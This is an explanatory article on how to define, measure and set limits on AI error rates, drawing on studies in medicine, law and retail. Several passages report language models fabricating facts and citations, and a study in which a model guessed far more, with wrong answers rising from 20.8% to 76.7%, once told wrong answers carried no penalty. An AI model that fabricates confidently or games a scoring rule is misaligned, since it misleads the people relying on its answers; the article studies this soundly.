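# Setting acceptable error rates for AI in medicine, law, customer service and everyday use

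## What counts as an error, and what is an error rate a rate of?

An acceptable error rate for an AI system is the share of mistakes that the people responsible for it will tolerate in order to use it. This matters because the systems that now answer medical questions, search case law, handle complaints and help with hobbies are built on large language models. These models learn from huge amounts of text to produce plausible continuations, some of which are false.

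An error rate is the number of wrong units divided by the number of units counted. A limit is the highest error rate at which someone approves a system for an intended use, meaning a stated task, group of users and setting. Whoever calculates the rate has to choose what to include in each of the two numbers, and those choices can change the rate from zero to 100% for the same system.

### One answer, six scores

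Suppose a customer tells a shop's chatbot that the kettle she bought five weeks ago leaks from the base, and asks what to do. The chatbot replies:

> You can return the kettle within 60 days of purchase. Bring your receipt or the card you paid with. The returns desk is on the second floor. The maker also guarantees the heating element for ten years under its Lifetime Boil scheme. Refunds reach your account within five working days.

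The reply makes five claims, and the ones about proof of purchase and refunds are right. The 60-day period is out of date because the shop cut it to 30 days last spring, but the chatbot's files still contain the old policy. The reply also gives the wrong location for the returns desk, which is on the first floor, but this error is harmless because a sign at the entrance will correct it. The Lifetime Boil scheme does not exist. The reply also leaves out the most important information for the customer, that the maker has recalled this kettle because water in the base can cause an electric shock.

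| Counting rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Claims that are false today | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Claims that the chatbot's files do not support | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Claims that the chatbot's files contradict | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Claims that could lead to an injury | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| Needed facts (return period, proof, place, recall) that are missing | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Answers with at least one false claim | 1 of 1 (100%) |

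The rule about contradicted claims is less rigorous than it sounds, because it catches only the wrong floor. Under the rule about injuries, a reply that could get someone electrocuted counts as error-free, because a missing warning is not a claim.

Researchers use rules like these in earnest, and the choice matters just as much. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight legal question-answering systems that first search a body of law and then write an answer from the passages they retrieve. For one system answering questions on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, 36.2% of answers contained a claim that the evidence either failed to support or contradicted. Counting contradictions alone, the figure was 5.3%. (On French-language civil law the narrower count sometimes came out higher than the broader one, a sign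 that the two counts rest on separate checks and that small gaps between them mean little.)

Much of the confusion comes from the word "hallucination", which researchers define in different ways. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) counts a sentence in a medical note as a hallucination if the transcript of the consultation does not support it, even if it is true of the patient. *HAD* (2025) separates contradictions of established facts from inventions that nobody can check, and exempts creative fiction. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 research papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24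 first authors surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish confident errors from expressions of uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

An error is any counted unit that is wrong. A fabrication is a statement presented as fact that the system made up or that its source does not support. An omission is a fact that the answer needed but left out. Outdated facts are errors too, but they should have their own label because the remedy is to update the files. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* groups them with false medical claims and gives fabricated citations a separate category. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) counts them separately. Of the 606 passages that an automatic checker flagged, 37 were mismatches between versions of a guideline and 235 were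 the checker's own mistakes. An error rate therefore also depends on the grader, the person or model that decides what is wrong.

### From claims to answers

The denominator of an error rate can be the number of claims, citations, answers, documents or whole cases. Das and colleagues define a claim as the smallest factual statement that someone can verify on its own. Artificial Analysis, which runs the factual-recall test *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also runs a benchmark of legal work in which a document with one material fabrication gets no credit, however good the rest is. Asgari and colleagues counted by sentence, finding fabrications in 191 of 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes (1.47%) and omissions of 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). These percentages can't meaningfully be added because their denominators differ. Across the study's 450 notes, the same counts average roughly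 one fabrication for every two or three notes and nearly four omissions per note.

A short formula links claims to answers. If each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, it has a probability 1 − *p* of being right. If the claims are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in the next neither more nor less likely, then all *n* claims in an answer are right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore

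1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At 1% per claim and 30 claims, that is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%.

| Claims in the answer | 0.1% per claim | 1% per claim | 5% per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 30 | 3.0% | 26.0% | 78.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% |

The formula can also be used to find the claim-level error rate needed to meet a target. For at most 1% of 30-claim answers to contain an error, that rate must be about 0.03%, or one wrong claim in 3,000. The same formula applies to whole cases. If a case draws on four 30-claim answers with a claim-level error rate of 1%, the chance of at least one error in the case is 70%.

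Errors are seldom independent. A system that retrieves the wrong statute will tend to get several things wrong in a row. At a claim-level rate of 1%, the share of 30-claim answers with an error can range from 1%, if the wrong claims fill whole answers, to 30%, if no answer contains more than one. The legal data fall between these extremes. The best system of Das and colleagues on the GDPR questions averaged 17.9 claims per answer and a claim-level rate of 1.5%, yet 20.1% of its answers contained an unsupported claim. Its 51 unsupported claims fell in 30 of 149 answers, whereas randomly scattered claims would have fallen in about 43. Errors clustered much more heavily in a weaker system's answers on civil law. With 17.9% of its claims unsupported and about six claims per answer, the formula for independent errors predicts errors in 70% of answers, but only 45.8% had one.

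When errors cluster, some users see few or none and others see many. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a small study of questions about supplied documents, 12 of 40 responses contained a fabrication, and the faulty responses from Google's Gemini averaged four fabrications each. Finding one error in such an answer is a good reason to discard all of it. Errors also cluster by type of question and user. The weaker civil-law system just described went wrong on 26.2% of the questions written from a legal expert's point of view and 80.0% of those written from an ordinary citizen's, so an overall average would badly mislead a citizen about how often to expect errors.

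### Frequency, severity and ease of detection

How often a system errs is separate from how much harm each error can do. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. By that test, 286 omissions and 84 fabrications were major. A fabrication was more likely to be major (44% against 16.7%), but omissions were much more common. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI advice on cases that physicians had referred to specialists and found the same pattern, with omissions making up more than 80% of the errors with potential for severe harm. A limit that covers only false statements would therefore miss most of the errors that could do serious harm.

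Counting only major errors can make two different kinds of error rate look similar. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results for the GPT-5 generation of 2025, shows that 4.5% of one model's claims were incorrect and 4.8% of its responses contained a major incorrect claim. With between seven and eight claims per response, the formula implies that around 29% of responses would contain an incorrect claim of any severity.

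Some errors are easier to notice than others. The kettle owner will find the right floor within a minute, but she may rely on the imaginary guarantee for years. The same is true in programming. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models for fabrications in computer code and found that in 21% of the fabrications, the code runs normally and is wrong only in what it claims to do. Because this code doesn't crash, programmers may put it into use without fixing it. Confident wording has a similar effect because, as Kim and colleagues point out, it gives readers no cue to check. The residual error rate, which counts the errors that remain after checking, matters most to the person affected. Errors that are hard to see make up a growing share of it as checkers remove the obvious ones.

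### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by passing the question to a person, so anyone reporting an error rate must choose whether to count abstentions in the denominator. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides *N* questions into correct answers *C*, wrong answers *W* and abstentions *A*. It reports both *W*/*N*, the share of all questions answered wrongly, and *W*/(*C* + *W*), the share of answers that are wrong. It also reports coverage, the share of questions the system answers.

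OpenAI's comparison of two 2025 models on a set of short factual questions shows how far apart the results can be. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of questions, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. Artificial Analysis uses a third denominator for what it calls the hallucination rate, counting only the questions that a model did not answer correctly.

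| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| questions the model answered | 54% | 76% |
| questions the model did not get right | 33% | 99% |

Abstaining cut wrong answers by almost two thirds and lowered the share of correct ones by only two percentage points, which is a good tradeoff. Still, more than half of the answers the cautious model gave were wrong. Current models do far better, but their error rates still depend on the denominator. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), so it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. Those errors make up about 57% of the questions it did not get right.

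The opposite risk is a system that meets its error limit by saying very little. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two models each answered 38.8% of questions about people, places and things correctly, but one fabricated on 30.0% and the other on 58.7%, because the first abstained more. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) noted in *AA-Omniscience* that a model that refused every question would have ranked fourth among the 36 they tested. Withholding advice can also be harmful. Wu and colleagues included an imaginary adviser that never recommended anything, and its inaction had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst AI model. An error limit therefore needs to come with a minimum share of questions the system must answer, and a refusal has to count as an omission when the person needed an answer.

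### Models and products

A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, usually measures a model, but people use products that combine one or more models with instructions, search tools and an interface. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model, a router that chooses between them, and smaller versions that take over once a user reaches a usage limit. Two people who ask that product the same question could get answers from models with different error rates.

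The rest of the system can affect errors as much as the model does. When Das and colleagues paired GPT-5 with two different search methods, 20.1% of its answers to the GDPR questions contained an unsupported claim with one method and 36.2% with the other. Asgari and colleagues added a step that broke each consultation into separate facts before the model wrote the note, and major fabrications rose from 4 to 25 across a batch of 25 notes.

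Test questions also differ from real ones, sometimes on purpose. In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI reports rates of wrong claims and of responses with at least one error, both on prompts it chose for their difficulty, and warns that neither rate reflects ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which people had flagged mistakes by earlier models, so its error rates should be well above those in daily use. Other tests can overstate how well a product performs. When Wu and colleagues typed a subset of their cases by hand into finished medical products, the results were lower than those from automated tests wherever they could compare the two, although the tests took place at slightly different times. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites reported fabrication rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, and interpreting any of them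 requires knowing the unit, grader, product and task behind it.

### Who sets the limit

Several parties help decide what error rate is acceptable, and they rarely decide together. The developer sets the first limit by deciding when a model is good enough to release and how readily it declines to answer. The hospital, law firm or shop that deploys the product decides which tasks to give it and who checks the output. Regulators can refuse approval for an intended use, and professional bodies can tell their members what they must verify. Courts usually act after an error has occurred, as when judges penalised lawyers for citing decisions that an AI system had invented. The user sets the last limit by choosing which answers to act on.

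Each party can also leave the choice of an acceptable error rate to someone else. According to Wu and colleagues, developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it, even though the models cannot reliably flag uncertain outputs. If the hospital assumes that the developer has tested for safety, no one has chosen a rate, and patients get whatever error rate the product has. If a shop's chatbot sends 10,000 replies a week and 2% contain a serious error, the shop has accepted 200 serious errors a week, even if no one there set a limit.

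## How can a limit be worked out from the cost of a mistake?

One way to choose a limit is to find the break-even error rate, at which a system would do as much harm as good. Working it out requires estimates of how much good a right answer does and how much harm a wrong one does, both compared with not using the system.

### The break-even error rate

Call the value of a right answer *B*, the cost of a wrong one *C* and the share of answers that are wrong *p*. An average answer is then worth

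(1 − *p*)*B* − *pC*,

which is positive only if *p* is below

*B* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose a right answer from a shop's chatbot saves $5 worth of time, and a wrong one costs $50 in wasted trips and complaints. The break-even error rate is 5/55, or 9.1%. For a hospital assistant that answers nurses' questions about drug doses, suppose a right answer saves $20 of a pharmacist's time, and a wrong one costs $20,000 on average because a few wrong answers injure someone. The break-even rate is then 20/20,020, or 0.1%. If each answer makes 30 independent claims, the hospital can accept only about one wrong claim in 30,000. These figures are illustrative, as are those below unless they come from a named source.

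A system that errs at exactly the break-even rate provides no net benefit, so that rate is an upper limit and the target should be lower. Even a system that meets the limit may not be the best choice. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) compared models by adding their running costs to the cost of their mistakes. On hard mathematics problems, slower and more expensive reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent, if delay didn't matter.

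*C* is an average over all wrong answers, including harmless ones. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) calculates expected loss by multiplying the failure rate by the chance that a failure causes harm and by the average loss when it does. In its lending example, 3% of decisions fail, 15% of those failures cause harm because reviewers miss them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. The average failure therefore costs $7,500, and the expected loss per decision is $225. By the break-even formula, a correct decision would have to be worth at least $232 to justify a 3% failure rate. If the lender counted only harmful failures in its error rate, *C* would have to be the full $50,000, because using $7,500 would discount the harmless failures twice.

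The harder problem is deciding whose costs to include. Zellinger and Thomson define the price of an error as what the organisation deploying the system would pay to avoid it. For a medical diagnosis, they multiply a typical malpractice payout of $500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. Their inputs give a chance of one in 1,500 and a price of $333, although they also describe the price as about $1,000. With a benefit of $20 per right answer, a cost of $333 would allow an error rate of 5.7%. Both prices leave out the harm to patients who never sue, so a limit based on either would favour the hospital over its patients.

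### When people already do the work

Often the alternative to an AI system is a person, who also costs money and makes mistakes. Let *c* be the cost of handling a case, *L* the loss from an error and *p* the error rate, with subscripts H for the human and A for the AI. The AI is cheaper overall if *c*<sub>A</sub> + *p*<sub>A</sub>*L*<sub>A</sub> is less than *c*<sub>H</sub> + *p*<sub>H</sub>*L*<sub>H</sub>. The limit on its error rate is therefore

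(*p*<sub>H</sub>*L*<sub>H</sub> + *c*<sub>H</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>) / *L*<sub>A</sub>.

Suppose people get 5% of cases wrong, an error costs $100 whoever makes it, and a case costs $6 to handle by hand and $0.50 by AI. People's errors then cost an average of $5 per case. The limit is the error rate at which the AI costs as much as people do in total, which is (5 + 6 − 0.5)/100, or 10.5%. The AI may make about twice as many errors as people because it is cheaper to run. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the limit depends on each.

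| Change to the example | Limit for the AI |
|---|---|
| No change | 10.5% |
| The AI costs as much per case as a person | 5.0% |
| Checking and rework raise the AI's cost to $5 | 6.0% |
| An AI error costs $200 because it is harder to notice | 5.3% |
| An error costs $10,000, whoever makes it | 5.1% |
| The deployer bears only a tenth of each loss | 60.0% |

When the stakes are high, the money saved by using AI justifies hardly any extra errors, and checking the AI's work can use up most of that saving. As Lijo (2026) notes in *Counting the Bandages*, OpenAI announced that its models could do a set of professional tasks roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts. In the accompanying paper, GPT-5's advantage fell to between 1.12 and 1.39 times once an expert reviewed the work and redid what failed.

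The last row matters most. Over 1,000 cases at the 10.5% limit, the AI saves $5,500 in handling costs but makes 55 extra errors, which also cost $5,500. The company keeps the saving, while its customers suffer the errors. If the company bears only a tenth of each loss, it will profit from switching to the AI until the AI gets 60% of cases wrong. Requiring the company to compensate customers in full would bring its own limit back to 10.5%. The calculation only compares total costs, so it doesn't establish whether matching people is the right standard.

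An organisation that knows its savings and error rates but not the cost of an error can solve the same inequality for that cost. In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, so it saves time overall only if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to fix. Lijo reports this threshold instead of assuming a cost per defect, so that readers can apply their own. He also points out that the person who bears the cost of a missed defect is often not the person who saved the time.

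### When to answer a single question

A system that can abstain can apply the same reasoning to each question. If its chance of being right is *q*, answering is worth *qB* − (1 − *q*)*C* on average. If abstaining is worth nothing, it should answer only when *q* exceeds

*C* / (*B* + *C*).

The threshold is 90.9% for the shop and 99.9% for the hospital. Each is 100% minus the break-even error rate, but the threshold applies to each answer separately, because an average error rate below the limit can include answers that aren't worth giving. Suppose the shop's chatbot gets 1,000 questions. It has a 1% chance of error on 900 of them and a 50% chance on the other 100. If it answers them all, 5.9% of its answers are wrong, which is below the 9.1% limit, and the total value is $1,755. If it declines the 100 doubtful questions, the value rises to $4,005.

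Abstaining can have a cost too, for example if a customer has to wait for a person. If that cost is *A*, the threshold falls to (*C* − *A*)/(*B* + *C*). If *A* is $10, the chatbot should answer whenever it is at least 72.7% likely to be right.

C. K. Chow described this rule for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), long before language models. Chow's reject option lets a system decline to classify an input. If a mistake costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, the system should classify only when its chance of being right exceeds 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, which sets the threshold at 80%. The system only has to estimate whether its chance of being right is above 80%, not whether it is 88% or 96%. For the shop, *c* is the break-even error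 rate. Declining forgoes $5, and a wrong answer leaves the shop $55 worse off than a right one, so *c* is 5/55, or 9.1%.

Physicians face the same choice when they must decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the classic rule of Pauker and Kassirer. If treatment gives a sick patient a net benefit *B* and a healthy one a net harm *H*, the physician should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). This equals *H*/(*B* + *H*), the same formula with *H* in place of *C*.

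In medicine, the threshold for acting can be low. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which physicians may treat even when it isn't very likely, with lung cancer, where they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy. A chatbot's advice to see a doctor today is more like the malaria treatment, since it may save a life and does little harm if it's wrong. The threshold also depends on the patient's values. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' version, a patient who gives the harms of treatment twice the usual weight has a threshold twice as high.

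### Why models guess

Language models often answer when this rule would have them abstain. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and three colleagues, offers two explanations. First, a model can't infer an arbitrary fact such as a birthday from a pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, it should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after initial training. Second, later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but ordinary scoring discourages this.

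Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and abstaining earns none. This amounts to setting *C* at zero, so guessing always has the better average score. Of ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but under its marking guide that reply could still score below a fair answer containing fabrications. Developers use such scores to choose between models, so they tend to choose models that guess.

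*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested how scoring affects guessing by giving o4-mini and GPT-5-mini 4,326 short factual questions. As in OpenAI's earlier comparison, GPT-5-mini, the more cautious model, made far fewer errors but also got fewer answers right, so it ranks below o4-mini on accuracy alone. When the prompt stated that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini started guessing as well. Its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, and it overtook o4-mini on accuracy, 21.8% to 20.2%. The experiment shows that a model's error rate can more than triple when wrong answers carry no penalty, but it doesn't show how much past scoring contributed to fabrication.

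As a remedy, both papers propose stating the penalty in the question. For a confidence target *t*, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *B* = 1 and *C* = *t*/(1 − *t*), the threshold *C*/(*B* + *C*) equals *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for the 75% target, an error that the later paper corrects.) *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains that statisticians weight unnecessary treatments by the same expression, *t*/(1 − *t*), when they compare medical tests.

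The shop's costs correspond to a penalty of 10 points and the hospital's to 1,000. The 2025 paper calls it impractical to base penalties on real harms, because these depend on the problem, the application and the users. That objection is fair for a benchmark meant for everyone, but someone approving a system for one intended use has already narrowed down all three and can estimate a suitable penalty.

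Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer isn't enough to make it abstain when it should. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with penalties of 3 and 9. The models mostly abstained more as the penalty rose, but all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tested whether models could choose the correct legal holding (the rule a court's decision rests on) from a list. When the list didn't include the correct holding, Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked a wrong one 37.8% of the time.

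Two approaches work better than a plain instruction. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) asked models how confident they were and then applied the threshold outside the model, which improved their scores at high penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) built the penalty into training, which produced models with different levels of caution. According to the review in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), models trained for a single penalty did better than an external threshold when penalties were high, while a model trained to adapt to any stated penalty responded only weakly. That result favours tuning a system to one intended use.

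Either approach still needs a model that can identify when it is likely to be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it can estimate its chance of success accurately. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) likewise warns against applying Chow's rule to confidence scores that are only estimates. The shop should therefore test whether answers the chatbot rates as 91% likely to be right are right that often.

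### Separate limits for severe errors

A single value of *C* works only if the mix of minor, serious and severe errors stays the same. Suppose a minor error costs $5, a serious one $100 and a severe one $10,000, and a right answer is worth $5. Systems X and Y both get 3% of answers wrong.

| | Minor errors | Serious errors | Severe errors | Expected loss per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 2.9% | 0.095% | 0.005% | $0.74 |
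| System Y | 2.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% | $11.00 |
| Limit | 20% | 1% | 0.01% | $3.00 |

Each system's right answers bring in $4.85 per question, so X is worth using and Y is not. Multiplying the rate of each kind of error by its cost and adding the results gives the expected loss. Dividing this loss by a reference cost, such as the cost of a serious error, gives a severity-weighted error rate.

The limits in the bottom row come from reversing the calculation. The deployer accepts an expected loss of at most $3 per answer, allots $1 to each class of error and divides that by the cost of an error in the class. A system at all three limits would still have a net gain of about $0.95 per answer. A cautious deployer could allot less to severe errors. Unlike a weighted total, separate limits prevent a system from making up for severe errors by avoiding trivial ones. Y meets the limits for minor and serious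 errors, but its rate of severe errors is ten times the limit. Missing warnings also need to count as errors in these classes, since omissions cause much of the severe harm in medical advice.

Models with the same error rate can differ in how severe their errors are. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) graded the answers of 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, to 10,000 questions, some of them designed to provoke fabrication. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B each got 58.6% wrong, but DeepSeek's errors became rarer much more slowly as severity increased. The severity scale measures how false an answer is, not how much harm it does, so an invented kettle guarantee would rank near the top, while a wrong dose might count as a moderate error.

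The weights need the same care. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026) rates mistakes in text recognition on five evenly spaced levels, by how hard they are for a reader to notice and repair. Even spacing is reasonable for ranking such systems, but it makes an undetectable error only four times as bad as an obvious one, while the costs in the table above differ by a factor of 2,000.

Limits also become ineffective if the deployer can loosen them after seeing the results. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes choosing a confidence threshold using one set of documents and testing it on another. If no threshold satisfies every constraint, the system is not allowed to process documents on its own, and nobody is allowed to relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

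### Objections

The formula needs only the ratio of *C* to *B*, so it can be used even if nobody can put a figure on the harm of a misdiagnosis or a lost court case. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* says that in medicine the relevant profits and losses are usually unknown and impossible to measure. But anyone who sets a limit has already implied a ratio. A limit of 1%, for example, treats a wrong answer as 99 times as bad as a right one is good. Physicians make the same kind of judgement when they decide whether to treat a patient. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that someone who would treat at a 5% risk of disease regards a missed case as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment.

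An implied ratio may not be justified, but stating it lets other people challenge it. The deployer can also try a range of ratios, much as *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* compares tests for opioid misuse at every treatment threshold from 5% to 50%. If a right answer is worth $20 and a wrong one costs between $1,000 and $20,000, the limit lies between 2% and 0.1%. A system with a 3% error rate fails at every cost in that range and one with a 0.05% error rate passes at every cost, so the exact cost matters only for systems with error rates between 0.1% and 2%.

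Rare catastrophes are harder to deal with. An error that costs $10 million and happens once in a million answers adds $10 to the expected cost of every answer, twice what a right answer is worth to the shop, but a test of 10,000 answers would miss it 99% of the time. Extrapolating from small mistakes doesn't solve the problem. When Wang used errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones, the forecasts were too low for 17 of the 21 models and too high for none.

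When the probability of a large loss is hard to estimate, the best response is to limit its size. A shop can prevent its chatbot from issuing refunds above $100, and a hospital can exclude the most dangerous drugs from its AI system's intended use. These limits are much easier to verify than an error rate of one in a million. *When Not to Automate* (2026) also argues for caution where harm is irreversible, because an organisation that keeps people in a role can still automate it later but can't undo the harm. The paper's procedure therefore allows one failed requirement to rule out automation, however well the system scores on everything else.

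Averages can also hide losses that fall on a few people. Suppose the shop's chatbot gives wrong answers to 4% of questions from nine tenths of its customers and to 40% of questions from the rest, perhaps because they write in another language. Its overall error rate is 7.6%, below the 9.1% limit. On average, most customers gain $2.80 per answer, while the others lose $17. Applying the limit to each group separately would reveal the problem, and the shop could then send the customers who are losing money to a person. This works only for groups the shop has thought to test. Compensation can help people in groups it has missed, if they notice the error and money can make up for it.

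The most fundamental objection is that some interests shouldn't be traded for money. If a million people each save $5, the formula counts a benefit of $5 million, which could outweigh the harm of wrongly evicting one family. Many people would reject that trade however large the savings. Defenders of the method can reply that rights should act as constraints, so the deployer first rules out unacceptable uses and then weighs costs only among the rest.

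A constraint can require that no one lose a home because of a machine's answer alone, and that someone with the power to reverse the decision hear any appeal. Zero errors would be an impossible requirement, because human officials wrongly evict people too. The objection is partly right, since the formula doesn't show which interests deserve such protection. Someone has to decide that before calculating the limit, and the organisation that keeps the savings shouldn't decide it alone.

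## Should AI be held to the human error rate or to a stricter one?

The harm from mistakes can be used to set a limit on an AI system's error rate, but deciding whether the system may err as often as the people who do the work now also requires a human baseline, meaning the error rate of people doing the same task under stated conditions. People's error rates differ so much that the choice of baseline alone can change the limit more than fivefold.

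### Which humans?

Suppose five clinicians each read a fifth of a hospital's scans and misread 4%, 6%, 8%, 12% and 20% of their share. The hospital is considering an AI system for the same scans.

| Standard | Limit for the AI |
|---|---|
| No worse than current practice (the mean of the five) | 10% |
| As good as the median clinician | 8% |
| As good as the best clinician | 4% |
| Clearly better than people (say, four to five times as safe as current practice) | 2% to 2.5% |
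| As good as a panel (three clinicians with 8% error rates, deciding by majority) | 1.8% |
| Better as a team | None, but clinicians using the AI must get fewer than 10% wrong |

The panel does so well because it errs only when at least two of its three members are wrong about the same scan. If each member errs on 8% of scans and their errors are independent, the chance of that is 3 × 0.08² × 0.92 + 0.08³, or 1.8%. Real experts tend to get the same difficult scans wrong, so a real panel would err more often.

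Under the team standard, the AI has to help clinicians correct more mistakes than it leads them to make. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians with AI support corrected 384 errors and introduced 46 across 1,300 assessments. But an average gain can hide losses for some clinicians. According to *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, the best physicians in another study made 26 wrong diagnoses without AI support and 38 with it.

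European transport regulation already uses current practice as a standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), under which a new system may add no more risk than the existing state of the art. France applies a related principle, GAME, to metros and trams. A 2003 decree requires any new or modified system to be at least as safe overall for passengers, staff and third parties as the existing system or comparable ones.

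"Overall" could be read loosely, but STRMTG's *Principe « GAME »* (2011), a guide from the French state's technical service for such transport, narrows its meaning. A system with known safety failings can't serve as the reference. Operators must compare metros with metros and trams with trams, and they can't offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments, with fewer individual ones, such as collisions with pedestrians. These rules would suit AI too. A hospital with an unusually bad record couldn't use that record as the limit for its AI, and a chatbot that gave more dangerous drug advice than pharmacists couldn't offset that by making fewer mistakes about opening hours.

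The baseline also has to stay fixed. Ziosi and colleagues describe how developers of the most capable AI systems variously compare them with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline moves, total risk can rise unnoticed. If each version may make 10% more errors than the last, the error rate nearly doubles in seven versions. A human baseline can change too, if clinicians lose practice once AI does most of the reading, so the hospital should measure their error rate before introducing the system.

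### What people say they want

When an AI tool for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis from X-rays misclassified its first patient at a Copenhagen hospital, the team introducing it realised that they had no acceptable error rate in mind. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) describe asking radiology staff at a morning conference in February 2022 how often radiologists and reporting radiographers may make mistakes on this task, and then how often AI may. The 44 people in the analysis accepted a mean error rate of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI.

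The poll was informal. Secretaries and administrators voted alongside radiologists, everyone answered the question about humans first, and the researchers didn't record who gave which answer. They also excluded a 45th person, who would have accepted error rates of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person shrinks the gap between the limits for humans and AI from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3. Neither the tool nor the human readers in earlier research would have met the 6.8% limit for AI on this task. The tool had a 13% error rate, and the human readers had disagreed with experts on 10–14% of knee X-rays, which is close to what the staff accepted from people.

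Other surveys asked clinicians which doctors AI should match or beat, instead of asking for a number. *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (Pecqueux, Riediger and colleagues, 2022) surveyed German surgeons in 2021. For screening, 45% of the 148 who answered wanted AI to at least match a specialist with more than 15 years of experience. For treatment decisions, 64% did. In a survey of British rheumatology staff, *Perceptions, knowledge and adoption of artificial intelligence in rheumatology* (Canagarajah, Saha and colleagues, 2026), 71% expected AI that predicts treatment outcomes to beat the average clinician, and 20% expected it to beat the best one. French cardiologists were more lenient. In *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, 48% would accept AI comparable to the average clinician. These answers can't be used to set an error limit until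 someone measures how often those clinicians are wrong.

Patients seem to care more about the error rate than about who makes the errors. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions made by AI* (Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield, 2026) asked readers of a British charity's newsletter to rank 13 ways of assessing eye scans. The error rate (5%, 10% or 20%) carried 34.4% of the weight in their rankings. Whether anyone checked the result carried 33.6%, and whether a human or an AI read the scan first carried 10.9%. These weights depend on the options offered, and the error rate would have mattered less if the choice had been between 5% and 6%. Only 181 of the 374 people who responded finished the survey, and some found the ranking too difficult.

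The average scores also imply that patients would prefer a reading with a 20% error rate that is checked by a second reader to an unchecked reading with a 5% error rate. They may have assumed that the second reader would catch most of the mistakes. If so, they were judging the error rate after the check, and a limit on the first reader's error rate alone would not reflect what they wanted.

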